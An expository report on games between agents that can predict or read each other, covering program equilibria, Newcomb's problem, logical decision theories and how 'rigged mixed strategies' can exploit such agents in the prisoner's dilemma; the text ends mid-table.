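# Rigged mixed strategies: how agents that predict each other can be exploited in games of cooperation

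## Games between agents that can predict each other

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Its standard models treat players as independent, meaning that one player's choice has no effect on what the others decide. A smaller literature in philosophy, economics and computer science covers players who aren't independent, such as copies of one another, good predictors of one another, or programs that can read each other's code. Such players can sometimes cooperate where independent players can't, even with no contract and no prospect of meeting again. They are also vulnerable to a kind of pressure that doesn't work on independent players.

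The games below are "cooperative" only in the everyday sense that the players can gain from cooperating. In economics, "cooperative game theory" is the study of coalitions whose members can sign binding agreements and must then divide the proceeds, so economists would call all of these games non-cooperative.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long term. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent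 counts as cooperating with the other suspect, confessing as defecting. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, put these numbers on the outcomes (Row's payoff comes first, and higher is better):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given action of the other player. Defection is the best response to both actions, so it *strictly dominates* cooperation. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 to 5 by switching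 alone. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, where each gets 3, to mutual defection, where each gets 1. An outcome lies on the *Pareto frontier* if nobody can do better without somebody doing worse. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that is not on it.

A player can also leave the choice to chance. A *mixed strategy* is a choice made by chance, with fixed probabilities over the available actions, and the usual assumption is that players care about the average payoff it brings. If Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, Row expects

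3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

since cooperating alone adds nothing. Two players who each toss a fair coin expect 2.25 apiece. If Row cooperates for certain and only Column tosses the coin, Row expects 1.5 and Column 4 (own calculations). Mixing doesn't rescue cooperation between independent players, because going from certain defection to certain cooperation costs Row 1 + *q*, which is a loss whatever *q* is. What mixing does is fill in the frontier. With these payoffs the frontier consists of all the outcomes in which at least one player cooperates for certain (own calculation). It runs from 5 for Row and 0 for Column, through 3 each, to 0 for Row and 5 for Column, so full mutual cooperation is only one of its points.

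### Players that submit programs

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that acts on their behalf and can read the other player's program before acting. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) defines the version for the prisoner's dilemma. Each program takes the opponent's program as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", possibly with a probability for each. A program that never finishes running is treated as giving some default answer, such as defection. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

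The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's program has the same text as its own, and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) for this program. Suppose Column has submitted it. If Row submits the same text, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Row submits any other program, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. So neither player has a reason to change, and mutual cooperation is now the result of an equilibrium, which it was not in the original game. The payoffs are the same, but Row can no longer switch to a program that defects without making Column defect too.

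Trivial differences in code can make the copy-matching program defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that it defects if one program has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gave even smaller examples: an extra space, or writing "if different, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if the same, cooperate, else defect". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but those who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, can't count on matching.

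Tests of the opponent's code that are looser than exact matching can be fooled. Oesterheld recalled a tournament of around 2014 in which many entrants checked the opponent's code for a particular word, and the winner, as he remembered it, contained the word and defected anyway. Later designs try to test the opponent's behaviour instead, by searching for a proof that it cooperates or by simulating it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes two of these designs. Unlike exact matching, they have to decide how to treat an opponent that cooperates only some of the time. Oesterheld gave the example of an opponent that cooperates 95 percent of the time, and said it was unclear how much it should be punished for the other 5 percent.

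### Newcomb's problem and the dilemma against a copy

In a program game, one player influences the other through an ordinary causal path, since Column's program takes Row's code as its input. The harder cases have no such path. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of them, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. She has already left, and nothing the agent does now can change what the box contains.

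*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The choice does not cause the box to be full or empty, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both. The same dominance reasoning leads Row to defect. At 99 percent accuracy, agents who take both boxes average $11,000 and agents who take one average $990,000 (own calculation). Defenders of CDT accept the arithmetic but reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she responds only to the act she foresees, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. Both sides accept Yudkowsky's observation in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) that a CDT agent who could bind itself to one box before the prediction would do so, because binding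 itself at that stage causes the million to be there.

David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason alike is a Newcomb problem for each of them. Suppose a CDT player faces an exact copy of itself, in another room, with the payoffs above. It holds the copy's choice fixed, finds that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does, and defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. But if the two must act alike, the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each, and a player who reasons from that fact cooperates.

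*Timeless decision theory* (TDT) is an attempt to make this second way of reasoning exact. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the theory in a 2009 post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, using the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the other one shows, though no signal has passed between them. Yudkowsky proposes drawing the result of the calculation as a separate node in the causal diagram, with both displays downstream of it, and treating one's own decision the same way. The copy's choice and the predictor's forecast are both downstream of the decision node, so a TDT agent cooperates with its copy and takes one box.

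*Updateless decision theory* came out of the same online discussions, from Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent chooses the answer its program should give to each possible input by considering everything that follows logically from that answer, even in possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai's example is a coin toss. On heads, someone asks the agent for $100. On tails, the agent receives $10,000, but only if a predictor judges that it would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen keeps its $100, but an updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more on average than one of refusing (own calculation, assuming the predictor is reliable).

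*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. FDT relies on what they call *subjunctive dependence*, in which two systems depend on the same function because both compute it, even if neither affects the other. Correlation alone isn't enough. In one of their cases, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion, unlike a good predictor, contains no model of the agent's reasoning. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses "logical decision theory" for the whole family.

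The weak spot in FDT is how an agent would find out what depends on its decision. To compare its options, an FDT agent has to suppose that a function gives an answer it does not in fact give. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never say how to work out probabilities under such an impossible supposition. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly objects that without a formal theory of logical causality, nobody can say how these agents learn what they need to know, even in principle. Thought experiments avoid the problem by stipulating the answer, for example that the opponent is a copy or that the predictor is reliable.

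*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that an FDT agent defects against an opponent that does not share its decision function, such as a CDT agent. The paper also considers an opponent whose decision matches the agent's own only 80 percent of the time. With the payoffs used here, cooperating against such an opponent yields 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, while defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Cooperation has the higher average payoff as long as the decisions match more than five times in seven, or about 71 percent of the time (own calculation). An FDT agent can therefore cooperate without being certain that the other player will make the same decision.

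### Superrationality

Before any of these theories existed, Douglas Hofstadter made the case for cooperating with agents like oneself in his *Scientific American* columns of the early 1980s, collected in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He argued that if reasoning settles what to do in a given situation, then all ideal reasoners in that situation reach the same answer. Either they all defect or they all cooperate, and anyone who sees this will cooperate. He called such thinkers *superrational*. He never published a full theory, according to LessWrong's *Superrationality*, but Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of the idea.

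Tohmé and Viglizzo define the superrational choice as the one with the highest payoff among outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. In the prisoner's dilemma, that choice is to cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1. Allowing mixed strategies doesn't change this. If both players cooperate with the same probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest at *p* = 1 (own calculation). In other games, superrational players do randomise. Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma offers a million dollars to anyone in a group of *n* who sends in a letter, provided that exactly one letter arrives. Nobody wins if they all send one or if none do, so the superrational choice is to send a letter with probability 1/*n*.

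The argument needs players in the same position, and it fails once their interests differ. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing (2 for her and 1 for him) and the other prefers ballet (1 and 2), and both get nothing if they go separately. "Do what we would both do" gives no answer, since she wants them both to choose boxing and he wants them both to choose ballet. Tohmé and Viglizzo conclude that the game has no superrational solution, even in mixed strategies. (They give one-third and two-thirds as the two players' preferred probabilities of boxing. Those are in fact the worst values for each, and the best are 1 and 0, but the conclusion stands.)

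*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrational reasoning to games where the players' positions differ. The players predict each other correctly whatever they do. Fourny repeatedly eliminates the outcomes that some player would have reason to reject, until at most one is left. In some games no outcome survives, but any that does lies on the Pareto frontier. Players may not randomise, so the result does not cover most of the frontier that mixed strategies make possible.

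### Choosing by the other player's dependence

The philosopher Peter Danielson gave the plainest version of the rule that many of these agents follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it tells a player to cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return but would defect if she defected, and to defect otherwise. A player who follows it gets 3 against a partner who meets that condition and 5 against someone who always cooperates. The rule is hard to follow. If one player intends to do whatever the other does and the other intends to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both intentions. And if a player has merely announced a conditional plan, it's unclear why anyone should expect her to carry it out once ignoring it would give her a higher payoff.

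In 2009, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post described TDT players in a dilemma who think their opponent is equally likely to follow TDT or CDT. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. The TDT players cooperate because that brings them 2.5 on average, while defecting brings only 1. Anyone who sends a CDT program against them therefore gets 6, where a TDT program would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that the original theory was for simpler cases, in which the other side's behaviour follows directly from one's own. He regarded it as an open question how to handle cases where each side's choice depends on how the other's depends on it, and also who moves first.

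A CDT player chooses the option that is best given what the other player does. A player using TDT or one of its successors predicts what the other will do in response to each of its own options, then chooses the option with the best result. When such a player is the *responder*, who must accept or refuse terms set by someone else, its answer depends on how the other player's choice depends on its own, and the other player may partly control that dependence.

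## What a rigged mixed strategy is and how much it can take

Suppose Column submits a program that cooperates with probability 0.99 if Row's program is certain to cooperate, and defects otherwise. Row reads this program before choosing what to submit. Column's program is a *rigged mixed strategy*, a commitment to cooperate with probability *q* < 1 if the other player cooperates, and to defect otherwise. The player who uses one is the *rigger*. Row, the responder, accepts the terms by cooperating and refuses them by defecting.

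The idea comes from an informal online comment thread about a program version of timeless decision theory. One participant asked whether an agent that considers how its opponent's choice depends on its own would lose payoff to that opponent, and gave the 99 percent offer as an example. Another called the move "99% rigging". The participants were thinking aloud and corrected themselves more than once, so the thread isn't much evidence about how well the idea works.

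### The arithmetic of accepting

If Row accepts, both players cooperate with probability *q*, and with probability 1 − *q* Row cooperates alone. On average

- the responder gets 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*,
- the rigger gets 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 2*q*.

At *q* = 0.99, the responder (Row) gets 2.97 and the rigger gets 3.02. Accepting seems reasonable for Row, who gets only 0.03 less than under full mutual cooperation and would get 1 by refusing. By the same comparison, Row does better to accept even much worse offers, since 3*q* exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 for every *q* above 1/3. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

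| Probability *q* that the rigger cooperates | Responder gets | Rigger gets | Responder's gain over mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full cooperation) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 3.02 | 1.97 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.34 | 1.02 | 4.32 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 4.33 | 0 |

A rigger facing a responder who accepts anything better than mutual defection can therefore get a payoff as close to 4.33 as it likes, while the responder gets barely more than 1. If the rigger cooperates with a probability of exactly 1/3, the responder does equally well by accepting or refusing.

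Row can't get better terms by cooperating only some of the time. If Row cooperates with a probability *p* below 1, the rigger defects and Row expects 1 − *p*, which is at most 1. If a more lenient rigger responded to Row's actual move instead of to *p*, Row would expect 3*pq* + (1 − *p*). That rises with *p* whenever *q* is above 1/3, so Row would still do best by cooperating for certain (own calculation).

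All accepted deals are on the Pareto frontier. With Row's payoff written first, they lie on the straight line from (3, 3) to (0, 5), stopping short of (1, 4.33), which is two-thirds of the way along. Row therefore has no counter-offer that both players would prefer, and can only ask for a different point on the line, where the rigger would get less. If Row refuses, the result is mutual defection, which is worse for both players than any of these deals.

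A deal on the frontier can still reduce the players' combined payoff. The payoffs add up to 5 + *q*, so the total falls from 6 under full cooperation to about 5.33 at the bottom of the range. The rigger gains only 2 points for every 3 the responder loses.

The 1/3 bound applies only to these payoffs. In general, if mutual cooperation pays *R*, mutual defection *P* and cooperating alone *S*, the responder does better by accepting whenever *q* is above (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*). With the payoffs of the 2009 commenter who worried about CDT programs (5 each for mutual cooperation, 6 for a lone defector), the bound falls to 1/5. The responder can then lose almost 4, while the rigger's payoff rises only from 5 to at most 5.8 (own calculation). In that game, a small gain is enough to give the rigger a reason to impose a large loss on the responder.

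### Blind mixtures and accidents

The rigger profits only because its cooperation depends on Row's. A *blind* mixture cooperates with probability 0.99 whatever Row does. Row still gets 2.97 by cooperating, but defecting now brings 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96, so Row defects and the blind mixer gets an average of 0.01 (own calculation). The two programs behave identically against a cooperator, but only the rigger gives Row a reason to cooperate, which is why it gets 3.02.

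Programs between these two cases cooperate with probability *q* against a cooperator and with some lower probability *r* against a defector. Row expects 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + 4*r* from defecting, so Row does better by cooperating only if *r* is below (3*q* − 1)/4. At *q* = 0.99, the program could cooperate with defectors 49 percent of the time and Row would still do better by cooperating. At *q* = 0.5 the limit is 12.5 percent, and near *q* = 1/3 it is close to zero (own calculations). To take as much as possible, a rigger has to defect against defectors with certainty, as the definition requires.

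An honest program that misfires is harder to tell apart from a rigger. Suppose Column is written to return cooperation every time, but its hardware flips the answer once in a hundred games when Row cooperates. The payoffs are again 2.97 for Row and 3.02 for Column, and no single play could show Row which kind of opponent it had met. The fault rate would be the same whether or not responders accepted it, so a responder who refuses to deal with the faulty program loses 1.97 without making it more reliable. A rigger, however, may have chosen to cooperate with probability 0.99 because it expected Row to accept. If it could have foreseen that Row would refuse, it might have offered full cooperation.

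### Threats, warnings and bluffs

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out most of the vocabulary for moves like this one while writing about nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he defined a threat as a declaration that you will do something in a given situation that you would clearly prefer not to do if the situation arose. A householder who says he will shoot a trespasser is making a threat, but if he says he will call the police, Schelling preferred the word "warning", because the householder would want to do that anyway.

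By this definition, the rigger's response to defection is a warning. Once Row has defected, the rigger needs no commitment to defect, because it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. It does need a commitment if Row is sure to cooperate, because it would then do best to defect outright and take 5 instead of keeping to the lottery it offered. So a rigged mixed strategy is mostly a promise, reduced from certain cooperation to a chance of it.

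The rigged strategy is still partly a threat, because the rigger refuses to offer more. If a responder cooperates with full cooperators but turns down an offer of 0.5, the rigger would rather raise *q* to 1 and get 3 than stand firm and get 1, but it has already committed to standing firm. Schelling compares this kind of commitment to a buyer making a final offer under a heavy penalty for changing it. The seller can then only take the price or lose the sale.

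The rigger doesn't need to deceive Row. It will in fact cooperate with probability *q* if Row cooperates and defect if Row doesn't, and the offer works better the more reliably Row can check both. A bluff, by contrast, depends on a false belief and fails against an opponent who can see the truth. The rigger also leaves the decision to chance by fixing the odds in its program, whereas someone who says only that he *may* carry out a threat admits, as Schelling pointed out, that the decision is still his.

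### Schelling's divisible promise

Schelling devoted a chapter of the book to adding chance to promises and threats. The chapter had circulated the year before as a RAND paper, *Randomization of threats and promises* (1959). He observed that in games of pure conflict, players randomise to stop an opponent from anticipating them. Where interests partly coincide, a player usually wants to be anticipated correctly, and chance instead lets players share things that can't be divided. Two people who can't cut an object in half can toss a coin for it, and a state that needs only a fraction of its eligible citizens for long military service can pick them by lottery.

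The same applies to promises. Someone whose only available favour is bigger than needed can promise a chance of it, which lowers both its expected value to the recipient and the expected burden on the giver. Schelling saw less need to do this with threats, because a threat has to be carried out only if it fails. Making a threat too large therefore adds no burden if it works, whereas a promise that works has to be kept in full, however large it is.

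That asymmetry explains why rigging is tempting. In the running dilemma, cooperation is an indivisible favour worth 3 to Row, but Row would cooperate in return for anything worth more than 1. A promise to cooperate for certain exceeds this threshold by 2. Choosing a *q* below 1 brings the promise's expected value to Row closer to the least Row will accept.

Schelling also gave reasons for scaling down a threat, one of which is that the threatened harm may happen by accident. A driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window may crash before the hitchhiker has had time to comply. Since the crash would hurt the driver too, he wants the smallest risk that will still make the hitchhiker comply. The rigger lacks this motive for restraint, because its defections on a cooperator are the source of its profit rather than accidents it would want to avoid. It limits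 how often it defects only because Row would otherwise walk away.

One of Schelling's worked examples comes close to a rigged strategy, though the game is a different one (Row's payoff first):

| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses i** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Row chooses ii** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Row prefers ii whatever Column does. Column prefers I if Row plays i, and II if Row plays ii. Without commitments, they play ii and II and get 2 each. Committing to i for certain doesn't help Row, because Column then plays I and Row still gets 2. Committing to ii for certain doesn't change the outcome.

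If Row commits to a coin toss between i and ii, Column expects 2 from choosing I and 1.5 from choosing II. Column therefore chooses I, and Row's average rises to 2.5. Row can gain more by raising the probability of ii to 0.6, the point at which Column is about to switch to II. Row then gets 2.6 on average and Column gets 1.6.

Row does better still if the odds can depend on what Column chooses. In Schelling's version, Row answers I with a lottery and II with i for certain. Choosing II would leave Column with 1, so Column chooses I if the lottery is worth more than that. Row can therefore raise the probability of ii up to 0.75. At that limit Row gets 2.75 and Column gets 1, half of what it had before Row made any commitment.

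This has the structure of a rigged mixed strategy, because the reward is left to chance and the penalty is certain. But Schelling's Row is harsher than the rigger in the prisoner's dilemma. When Column plays II, Row gets one point less from i than from ii, so the penalty is a real threat, one Row would rather not carry out. If Row used its preferred reply as the penalty, as the rigger does, Column could always secure 2, the probability of ii could not go above 0.5, and Row would get 2.5 (own calculation). The threat raises Row's payoff by a quarter of a point and lowers Column's by a whole point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rigger gives up nothing by punishing Row, because the same action protects the rigger.

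### Leaders who commit to odds

Economists study commitments like these as *leadership games*, also called Stackelberg games. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and plays a best response. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, asked what the leader gains when the strategy may be a mixture. They found that the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players choose simultaneously. (Some games with ties allow a range of leader payoffs, and the result then applies to the range as a whole.)

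The leader can always commit to the mixture she would have played in the equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best response to it. So if the follower breaks ties in her favour, committing leaves her no worse off, and she may find a better mixture. In Schelling's table, for example, the only equilibrium gives Row 2, but an unconditional commitment to the right odds gives Row almost 2.6.

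The result also covers *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. Von Stengel and Zamir kept this conclusion in the journal version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010). *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives an easier proof by rewriting the leader's problem as a single linear program. Computer scientists have mostly studied how hard it is to compute the best commitment. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) cites Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) for earlier work on that question, and extends the setting to leaders who can also commit to payments that depend on the outcome.

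In the prisoner's dilemma, though, a leader who commits to cooperate with some fixed probability is a blind mixer, and the follower defects against every blind mixture. The leader's best commitment is therefore to defect for certain, which gives a payoff of 1, the same as in the equilibrium. Committing to a mixture can help the leader here only if the mixture depends on what the follower does.

That extra step has its own literature, mostly in control engineering. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) surveys games in which the leader announces a function that assigns one of its own actions to each action the follower might take. Applications include road tolls and electricity prices. Ordinary leadership is the special case in which the function is constant. The rigger's function has two values, *q* if the responder cooperates and zero if it doesn't.

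An example that Groot and colleagues take from earlier work shows how much a conditional announcement can shift the outcome. The leader picks a number *x*, the follower picks a number *y*, and each tries to minimize their own cost. The leader's cost is (*y* − 5)² + *x*², and the follower's is *x*² + *y*² − *xy*. The leader would like *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, but if she simply announces 0, the follower also picks 0 and her cost is 25. The best fixed number she can announce is 2. The follower then picks 1, so her cost is 20 and his is 3. If she instead announces the rule *x* = 2*y* − 10, his lowest-cost reply is *y* = 5, which makes *x* zero. Her cost falls to zero and his rises to 25. (The costs are this report's own calculations.)

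The follower in that example can't leave. Contract theory, the branch of economics about agreements between a principal and an agent, usually lets the agent leave, which limits how bad the terms can be. As Groot and colleagues note, that limit doesn't appear directly in the standard reverse Stackelberg formulations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the responder can always defect and be sure of at least 1, and the 1/3 bound comes from that guarantee.

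### What conditional commitments can reach

Two players' conditional commitments can contradict each other, as when one player commits to copying the other and the other commits to doing the opposite. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by letting each commitment depend on the other player's commitment but not on the action it produces. For example, a retailer's advertisement may respond to the text of a competitor's advertisement but not to the resulting price. Under this rule, two riggers who meet get a definite but poor result. Each requires the other to commit to cooperate with certainty and neither does, so both defect and get 1 (own calculation).

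Kalai and colleagues illustrate their version of the prisoner's dilemma with a divorcing couple who can hire "flexible" lawyers. These lawyers work much like the copy-matching program, in that they cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Either spouse can still appear without a lawyer, so neither is forced into the scheme.

Their general theorem covers more than this fair outcome. With a rich enough set of voluntary commitments, every possible payoff pair that gives each player at least what it could secure alone is the result of some equilibrium. (If an outcome needs chance, the players make the random draw jointly, whereas a rigger sets the odds itself.) In the running dilemma each player can secure 1, so the theorem covers both 3 each and a lopsided split of 1.02 for Row and 4.32 for Column. Such a split can be stable, meaning that neither player can gain by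 changing its commitment alone.

By the same theorem, 4.32 for Row and 1.02 for Column is also an equilibrium result. The dilemma is symmetric, so its payoffs give no reason to expect Column to be the rigger and Row the responder. Any such reason has to come from outside the payoff table, such as from how each player reasons about the other or which commits first.

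## How an agent that reads its opponent's program meets the rigger

Whether Row gives in to a rigged offer depends on how Row decides. In 2012 the pseudonymous writer orthonormal tried to turn timeless decision theory into a program, in *Decision Theories, Part 3.75* and several earlier posts on the forum LessWrong. The comment thread about 99 percent rigging was a discussion of the first version of that program.

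For a program game, orthonormal wanted one general rule that would defect against programs that always defect or always cooperate, but reach mutual cooperation with its own kind. The rule could not include an instruction to recognise copies of itself, because two programs can behave identically without either being able to prove it.

### Trying on policies

In the simplest attempt, Row works out how Column would treat a program that always cooperates and one that always defects, then copies whichever does better. This works in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor can easily foresee what a program that always takes one box will do. But it fails against a copy of itself. If Column runs the same procedure, it will defect against both of these programs, so Row calculates a payoff of 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and both players defect.

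The next version has a longer list, with policies that depend on what Row predicts Column will do. With two actions on each side there are four policies: always cooperate, always defect, do the same as Column, or do the opposite. *Decision Theories, Part 3.5* calls the simple programs that follow such policies *masks*, and the agent that chooses among them Masquerade. The most important mask is FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Masquerade works in four steps:

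1. For each mask, work out what Column would do against it and what payoff the mask would get.
2. Pick the mask with the highest payoff.
3. Run the sanity check, which means trying to prove that Column will treat Row itself the way it would treat that mask.
4. If the check succeeds, do what the mask would do. If it fails, or if no mask does better than mutual defection, play a safe default such as a Nash equilibrium strategy, which here means defecting.

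Against a program that always cooperates, the defecting mask gets 5, so the check succeeds and Row defects. Against one that always defects, no mask gets more than 1, so Row defects again.

Without the third step, Row would be easy to exploit. The comments on *Decision Theories, Part 3.5* describe such an agent, called TrustingBot. It finds that a TDT opponent would cooperate with FairBot, so it cooperates too. The opponent finds that TrustingBot's choice depends only on how others treat the masks, so it defects. With the payoffs used here, TrustingBot gets 0 and its opponent gets 5.

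Each mask amounts to a proposed deal of the form "if I work out that you are doing this, I will do that". Row looks for the deals Column would take, picks the best one for Row, and uses the sanity check to find out whether Column is taking it. They exchange no messages, since each learns of the offer and the acceptance by predicting the other.

### Why two copies cooperate

When two of these agents meet, the best deal on the list is to cooperate if the other does. Each agent will then cooperate if it can prove that the other will. It isn't obvious that either proof exists, since each seems to depend on the other.

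Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, supplies the proof. It says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both agents cooperate. If there were a proof of S, each agent could find in it a proof that the other cooperates, and so each would cooperate, which would make S true. The agents' own proof system can carry out that reasoning, so it proves the conditional statement that the theorem requires. By the theorem, it therefore proves S. (This short form comes from a commenter on orthonormal's post.)

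The argument assumes that each agent can prove that the other has reached the sanity check with a cooperative mask. That assumption was wrong for the first version, and its author later added a warning that the main result was flawed as written.

*Decision Theories, Part 3.5* explains the flaw through a match between Masquerade and FairBot. To cooperate, FairBot has to prove that Masquerade will choose a cooperative mask. This requires proving that no other mask could defect against FairBot and still get its cooperation, for a payoff of 5. If FairBot's proof system is consistent, no mask could, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. An outsider can use this argument, but FairBot can't, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Giving one agent a stronger proof system solves the problem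 for that pair, but not for two copies of Masquerade, since neither copy's proof system is stronger than the other's.

Orthonormal's repair cut the list of masks for the prisoner's dilemma to two, FairBot and the program that always defects, which removed pairs of masks whose behaviour towards each other was too hard to prove. It also gave the agents a sequence of proof systems. The first is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and each later system adds the axiom that the one before it is consistent. In each system, the new FairBot looks first for a proof that its opponent cooperates and then for a proof that it defects, and it copies the first move it can prove. This order ensures that two FairBots cooperate.

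The proof then uses successively stronger systems. Peano arithmetic proves that FairBot cooperates with itself, and the next system proves that FairBot defects against a constant defector. The third proves what Masquerade does against each mask, and the fourth proves that two copies of Masquerade cooperate. The proof is informal, and a few readers checked it. One found a gap in the step about Masquerade and FairBot, and another filled it. The proof gives the agents access to an idealised oracle that no real program could consult, although orthonormal expected a version with limits on proof length to work too.

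### Adding rigged policies to the list

The repaired agent was also supposed to be "un-exploitable", which orthonormal defined to mean that whenever its opponent does at least as well as in the default equilibrium, the agent does too. This rules out what happened to TrustingBot but not rigging, because even a rigger that cooperates with probability 0.34 leaves the responder slightly better off than mutual defection would. So an agent can be un-exploitable in this sense and still lose almost all of the gains from cooperation.

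Orthonormal proved the result for certain cooperation and certain defection only. For other games, the plan was to list every deal with a "stick", meaning a Nash equilibrium, and a "carrot", meaning an outcome that both players prefer to it. A rigged mixed strategy fits that description if the carrot can be a lottery. Suppose, then, that Row's list includes policies that respond to probabilities, and that Row can work out an opponent's probabilities correctly. Three of these policies are enough to show what happens against three kinds of opponent (Row's payoffs, own calculations):

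| Row's policy | Blind mixture, 0.99 | Hard-coded rigger, 0.99 | Strategic rigger, 0.99 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 4.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Lenient: cooperate in return for any chance above 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Strict: cooperate only in return for certain cooperation | 4.96 | 1 | 3 |

The blind mixture treats every policy alike, so Row does best by defecting. The hard-coded rigger makes the same 99 percent offer to everyone, and only the lenient policy gains anything from it. Row adopts that policy, the sanity check succeeds, and Row accepts 2.97. Row would accept any hard-coded offer above 1/3 by the same procedure.

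The strategic rigger offers to cooperate with probability 0.99 if it predicts that Row will accept, and with probability 1 if it predicts that Row will insist on full cooperation. When Row tries out the strict policy against this program, the program cooperates fully and Row gets 3, compared with 2.97 from being lenient. So Row chooses the strict policy and checks whether Column will cooperate for certain. If Column offers 0.99 anyway, the check fails and Row defects.

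One participant in the thread explained that Row wants to defect against the 99 percent offer and cooperate with the full offer, because the other side then does best by making the full offer. The algorithm's author agreed that the algorithm would defect against a mixed offer from an opponent that would have cooperated fully if nothing less had worked.

A hard-coded rigger and a strategic rigger might both cooperate 99 times in 100 against a cooperating Row. Row treats them differently because of what each would have done against a stricter opponent. That comparison goes beyond the original theory, which, as Yudkowsky admitted, covers only opponents whose choice follows directly from one's own. This includes the hard-coded rigger but not the strategic one, whose offer depends on how Row's choice depends on the offer. If Row reasons the same way about Column, there is an infinite regress,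 which Yudkowsky could resolve only where the two sides were predictably symmetric.

### When both agents rig

Suppose both players are Masquerade agents with rigged policies on their lists, and that the available values of *q* are 0.4, 0.99 and 1. Row ranks the possible deals by its own payoff (own calculations):

| Deal | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
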